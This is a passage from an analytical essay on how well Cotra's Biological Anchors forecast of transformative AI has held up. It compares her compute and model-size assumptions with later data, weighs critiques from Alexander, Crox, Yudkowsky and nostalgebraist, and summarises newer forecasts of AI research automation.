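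She then weighted her estimates of the compute needed. She gave the three based on neural networks a combined 65%, including 30% for the medium horizon. She gave the genome and evolution estimates 10% each, and the estimate based on a human lifetime 5%. The last 10% covered the possibility that all of them were far too low. This gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. She rounded the median to 2050 to avoid implying too much precision.

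The short-horizon estimate, for example, is 10³¹ FLOP. In 2020 that much computation cost $100 trillion. By about 2035, chips and algorithms would each be about 60 times better, reducing the cost to $29 billion. A budget that started at $1 billion in 2025 would also have grown to $29 billion by then.

The table repeats this calculation for all three horizons, with better algorithms halving the compute needed every 2.5 years and US GDP growing by 3% a year from $21 trillion in 2020. The last column shows the results if training needed a hundred times less compute, which is roughly what removing the factor of ten would do.

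| Horizon | Training compute | Affordable in | Affordable with a hundredth of the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 10³¹ FLOP | 2035 | 2030 |
| Medium | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP | 2044 | 2038 |
| Long | 10³⁸ FLOP | 2058 | 2050 |

The later dates are earlier than in Cotra's forecast because the calculation leaves out her limits on how much algorithms can improve. The gaps between the columns are more informative than the dates.

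### What the factor of ten is worth in years

With Cotra's inputs, the factor of ten delays transformative AI by five to eight years. The delay grows because spending reaches its cap in the early 2040s, after which only cheaper chips, better algorithms and ordinary economic growth make the model more affordable to train.

Forecasters often combine these trends into effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If effective compute triples in a year, developers can train a model that would have needed three times the compute they had a year earlier. A model ten times larger takes 63 to 100 times the training compute, and how much later it can be trained depends on how fast effective compute grows.

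| Yearly growth in effective compute | Time to grow 63 times | Time to grow 100 times |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times (Cotra's inputs, spending at its cap) | 7.0 years | 7.8 years |
| 2.5 times (Cotra's inputs, 2025 until the cap) | 4.5 years | 5.0 years |
| 3.6 times | 3.2 years | 3.6 years |
| 10.7 times | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander gives the last two rates as the growth forecasters expected and the growth that happened. At the actual rate, even a tenfold error in the model's size would move the date by less than two years.

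### Why the forecast was too slow

Alexander took his figures from John Crox, who in 2025 compared Epoch AI's data with a model that Tom Davidson published in 2023. Davidson's model extended Cotra's to include AI systems speeding up the research that improves them.

Cotra and Davidson came close on spending and on the price of computation. Neither allowed for companies running each training job for longer, and both badly underestimated how fast algorithms would improve. They expected algorithmic efficiency to grow 30% a year, but it tripled every year. Training compute alone grew 3.6-fold a year, coincidentally the rate they had expected for effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Measured in orders of magnitude, algorithms account for about three quarters of the error in their forecast of effective compute.

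AlexNet turned out to be a poor guide to the speed of algorithmic progress. Later research found that the measured speed can vary tenfold with the difficulty of the task. Researchers had already found most of the easy efficiency gains on a task like AlexNet's, but the most advanced language models still had much room for improvement.

Such errors compound. Over six years, growth of 3.6 times a year increases effective compute about 2,000-fold, while growth of 10.7 times a year increases it about 1.5 million-fold. The second increase is nearly 700 times the first, and that ratio is several times the increase in training compute from making the model ten times larger.

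Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had criticised this part of the forecast in 2022. He had two more years of data than Cotra and expected faster algorithmic progress. He also thought the forecast was overconfident because it used fixed values for that progress and for the price of computation. If Cotra had given each a range, early dates would have looked more likely. She gave less than a 10% chance to the early dates that many forecasters now consider most likely.

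The forecast of how fast effective compute would grow has clearly failed. But nobody knows how far off the 2052 date is, because transformative AI, which Cotra defines as AI that makes the economy grow ten times faster, didn't exist in December 2026. In that respect, Alexander's verdict that the conclusion was 20 years too late is premature.

### Whether the requirement was also too large

In 2022, before most of this data existed, Cotra moved her median forecast to about 2040 and raised her probability for 2036 from 15% to 35%.

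Her most important reason was that she had lowered the requirement from a model that could replace almost any remote worker to one that could automate most AI research. She thought that much faster research would soon produce models that could do the rest. Automating one field should take a noticeably smaller model than automating all of them. Programming also gives quick feedback, and a model that speeds up AI research might not need to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. She therefore lowered her estimates of both model size and horizon length.

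This is some evidence that her original size estimate was too large for the purpose. But it doesn't show that networks use computation better than she had thought, since she was now estimating the model size needed for a narrower job.

Cotra also decided that her figure of 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar for 2020 was almost ten times too low. At her growth rates, that correction makes a given training run affordable about two and a half years earlier. The rental price of H100 chips in 2026 fits the original figure better, though companies that own their chips pay less.

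Crox's work suggests that the compute requirement contributed more to the forecast's error than Alexander says. Alexander writes that Davidson's model gives a date of 2030 with Epoch AI's numbers, but Crox had made two changes and tried them separately.

| Change to Davidson's model | Date of full economic automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Faster growth in effective compute | Late 2034 |
| Smaller compute requirement | 2032 |
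| Both | Late 2028 |

His average date is 2030 after both changes and some allowance for slowing growth. On these figures, setting the requirement too high added about as much to the forecast's error as the growth rates did.

Crox cut the requirement from 10³⁶ FLOP to 2 × 10³², a factor of 5,000. If the whole reduction came from model size, the model would shrink from ten times the size of the brain to about a tenth of its size. But a shorter horizon would also lower the requirement, and his figure is uncertain. He guessed that AI systems of 2024 could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks, though he thought the share could be anywhere from 0.25% to 15%. He then used Davidson's estimate that going from 1% to 100% takes a millionfold increase in effective compute.

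The models of 2026 allow a rough check of the forecast. GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP to train, so a 1.5 million-fold increase brings the largest models to roughly 10²⁹ FLOP, counted as the compute their training would have taken with 2020 algorithms. Cotra's formula requires about that much for a model the size of one brain with a short horizon. The world economy isn't growing ten times faster, so that much compute probably wasn't enough, unless models capable of speeding up growth that much already exist and businesses have been slow to use them.

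At the same rate of growth, effective compute would pass 10³¹ FLOP, the short-horizon requirement for a model ten times the size of the brain, in 2028. If transformative AI arrived that year, the date wouldn't clearly distinguish an error in model size from an error in horizon length. It would fit a model ten times the size of the brain, but it would fit a brain-sized model with a horizon a hundred times longer equally well, because at the same horizon the smaller model needs only about a hundredth of the training compute.

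The model of 2028 would not have to be ten times the size of a brain either. Cotra's factor describes the techniques of 2020, and efficiency tripled every year for the next six years, cutting the compute needed about 730-fold. If developers split that gain evenly, in orders of magnitude, between smaller models and less data, ten brains in 2020 would correspond to about 0.4 of a brain in 2026. A model of that size would still do over 350 times as much computation per subjective second as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

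### What training costs in 2026

Building a cutting-edge model now costs billions of dollars, according to *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026). Only five companies have been able to spend that much, and the essay describes just two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, as leading the field.

AI companies spend most of their computing money on experiments, other models and serving customers, rather than on the final training run. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4.5, from early 2025, cost about $400 million to train, while OpenAI spent $7 billion on computing in 2024. Cotra's guess of a $1 billion run in 2025 was therefore reasonable for a single run, but far below what a company must spend to be able to attempt one.

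The earlier estimate of $20 trillion to train a model ten times the size of the human brain in 2026 allowed for cheaper chips but assumed the algorithms of 2020. Dividing the compute by 730 lowers the price to about $27 billion.

| Model | Compute with 2020 algorithms | Compute with 2026 algorithms | Cost at 2026 rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One brain, short horizon | 10²⁹ FLOP | 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP | $300 million |
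| Ten brains, short horizon | 10³¹ FLOP | 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP | $30 billion |
| One brain, medium horizon | 3 × 10³² FLOP | 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP | $800 billion |
| Ten brains, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP | 4 × 10³¹ FLOP | $80 trillion |

Several companies could pay for the cheapest of these training runs, and $30 billion is well under 1% of US GDP, but nobody could pay for the most expensive. The threefold yearly gain comes from models that do roughly what existing models do, so it may not apply to a much larger network that has to learn from long tasks. Cotra had lowered her own estimate of the yearly gain for the same reason. If she was partly right, the true costs are higher than those in the table.

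Chip supply has so far kept up with demand better than one might expect. According to *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, the world's AI computing capacity has grown a thousandfold since the start of 2022. Chipmakers were already producing close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could switch factories to AI chips. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* cites an Epoch AI estimate that capacity doubles every seven months. At that pace, capacity would have grown less than 200-fold by May 2026, when the essay came out, so either growth was faster at first or the two sources count differently.

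More powerful chips also help. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Broadcom shipped about 65% more of Google's AI chips in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and that the total computing power of the chips shipped doubled. But supply is very uneven, and the average price of computation matters little to a developer who can't get enough chips in one place. A Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

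In 2025, Crox estimated that electricity would become a serious constraint on a single training run at about 10²⁹ FLOP, chip production and data at about 10³⁰, and communication within data centres at about 10³¹. These figures are for operations actually performed, with no adjustment for better algorithms. He also expected spending to slow down around 2030, when each leading company would need hundreds of billions of dollars for its next data centres.

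The factor of ten could decide whether a model fits within those limits. If algorithms keep tripling in efficiency until 2030, a medium-horizon model ten times the size of the brain will need about 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP, five times the level at which Crox expected trouble with electricity. A brain-sized model will need a hundredth of that and fit easily. So if growth in compute stalls, an error in the size estimate could again shift the forecast by several years, as it did with Cotra's original inputs.

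### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky rejected any comparison with the brain's computation and thought that no improvement to these inputs would make the method work. His main example in the essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* was Hans Moravec, who in 1988 used his estimate of the brain's computing power to predict human-level AI by 2010. By then, the fastest supercomputers did more than 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which exceeded what Moravec thought a brain required, but nobody could write a program that made one of them think like a person.

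Yudkowsky thought Moravec's forecast failed whether or not the biology was right, because Moravec had assumed that a given amount of computation would yield a given amount of intelligence and had no way to know that. Cotra accounted for the computation used in training, but she still had to assume that the first successful design would be a large neural network with a certain number of parameters and a certain horizon. Yudkowsky thought the design might include major parts that weren't neural networks, in which case her quantities might not describe it.

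Yudkowsky also made a partly testable prediction. He expected that GPT's exact design, enlarged to the size of a brain and trained by the usual methods, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, at about the level he imagined for GPT-4. Developers have since gone well past GPT-4 with networks much smaller than a brain. But they used new kinds of training and long chains of reasoning as well as scale, so the exact design was never properly tested. Still, Alexander thinks no change since 2020 has been as fundamental as the one Yudkowsky had in mind.

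Yudkowsky's dates have nevertheless held up better than Cotra's. He reasoned that AI would come early whether or not deep learning worked quickly, because if existing methods would take until the 2050s, people would find better ones first. *Biological Anchors* reports that he gave the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously.

He also thought Cotra's date looked suspicious. The writer Charles Platt had joked that forecasters always put powerful AI 30 years away, and in 2020 Cotra's median estimate was 2050. Karnofsky replied that the method didn't force anyone to that answer. His own median was about 2060, and he knew people who had read the same report and expected transformative AI within 15 years.

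Karnofsky also judged Moravec far more kindly. In 1988 most people would have said that human-level AI was nowhere close and not worth thinking about. If it arrives between 2025 and 2040, Moravec's forecast of 2010 to 2020 will have been much closer than that view. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) similarly calls the record of brain-based forecasts surprisingly good. Around 2000, Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, both predicted human-level AI for the late 2020s.

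That record is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it covers only a few people and none of their later dates has arrived. In 1999, Moravec also moved his forecast from 2010 to 2040, and a forecaster who has named both dates is likely to look fairly accurate whatever happens.

### The date as a bound

Karnofsky thought the most important reply was that the method only puts bounds on the date. Cotra had also written that the probability that one particular route is affordable should be lower than the probability that transformative AI exists. But she also saw reasons for delay, such as missing data, safety testing and regulation, and ultimately treated her median as a rough central estimate.

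The argument works well against someone who thinks transformative AI is centuries away. To reject the bound, they must explain why brute force would fail even with astronomical amounts of computation. Yudkowsky thought it would fail, at least with GPT's design. Karnofsky thought something close to that design, refined over decades, was a strong candidate, and progress since then has supported Karnofsky's view.

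An upper bound doesn't rule out AI arriving early, however. Karnofsky accepted this, and said that the report gave people who expected AI soon for unrelated reasons no grounds to change their minds. Yet the forecast also gave AI less than a 10% chance of arriving before 2031, which readers could easily take as evidence that they had plenty of time. That chance was so low because of the size requirement, which the bounding argument supports less than any other part of the forecast.

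### The dependence on hardware

nostalgebraist's complaint was a different one, which was that most of the report's elaborate biology hardly affected its conclusion. As Alexander summarises the argument, Cotra assumed that Moore's law, the long trend towards cheaper computing, would continue for decades. If it does, even absurdly large requirements become affordable eventually.

If the earlier calculation is repeated with the price of computation frozen at its 2020 level, the short-horizon model becomes affordable in 2041 instead of 2035, the medium-horizon model in 2066 instead of 2044, and the long-horizon model in 2093 instead of 2058. Spending stops helping much once it reaches its cap, so the later dates depend heavily on chips getting steadily cheaper.

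Alexander answers that every forecast has background assumptions, such as no meteor hitting the Earth, and that transformative AI now seems likely to arrive before Moore's law ends. This answer is reasonable for dates around 2030, but it would be a poor one if progress slowed and the later dates in Cotra's distribution became relevant again.

He gives nostalgebraist more credit for a passing remark. The forecast of algorithmic progress rested on one study of image classifiers, and nostalgebraist complained that Cotra had spent her time on the wrong things. The complaint was fair, given how much that input turned out to matter. An extra month on algorithms would probably have improved the overall forecast more than one on the size of the brain.

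### Forecasts that leave out the brain

By the end of 2025, the AI Futures Project thought that AI systems' performance on tests was better evidence of what human-level AI requires than any comparison with the brain. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* keeps Cotra's idea of effective compute but bases the requirement on METR's measurements of the length of coding tasks that models can complete. The project extended the trend, guessed what task length would be enough to replace all of a company's programmers, and worked out how much effective compute would be needed to reach it.

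This replaces one uncertain judgement with another, because nobody knows what length of task is enough or whether the trend will speed up as models improve. By August 2026, the project had added two alternatives that extrapolate the growth in programmers' productivity and in AI companies' revenue.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved even further from Cotra's approach, as none of their methods uses the size of a model or a brain. They forecast when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive, meaning that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its AI ones.

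| What they extended | Predicted arrival |
|---|---|
| AI systems' skill at choosing and interpreting experiments | By the end of 2027 |
| Researchers' own reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| The speed-up in research for each gain on an index of AI capabilities | July or December 2027 |
| The project's full model, limited to runs that match recent data | February 2027 |

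All of them concluded that such a system would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would exist before 2028. These milestones are narrower than Cotra's economic one, so the dates aren't directly comparable with 2052.

Their most important evidence was a METR investigation, which estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before and that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase. METR thought the true speed-up could be from 1.3 to 3 times. The project's most aggressive forecast, made less than three months earlier, had given an effect that large less than a 4% chance. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes Cotra, who now works at METR, as saying that her colleagues' report suggested Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold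 for "dramatic acceleration".

Several of the methods use data from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. An error in how the company measures its own progress would shift more than one of the dates. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi agreed with the direction of the update but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* disputes the test results that many such forecasts extrapolate. Data from inside OpenAI and Google shows that the tasks models can reliably complete there are much shorter than the trends imply. At OpenAI, the length of task that models complete 80% of the time also grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. This is a serious problem for forecasts built on that trend, but less of a problem for those built on METR's investigation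 of Anthropic, which tried to measure the pace of research directly.
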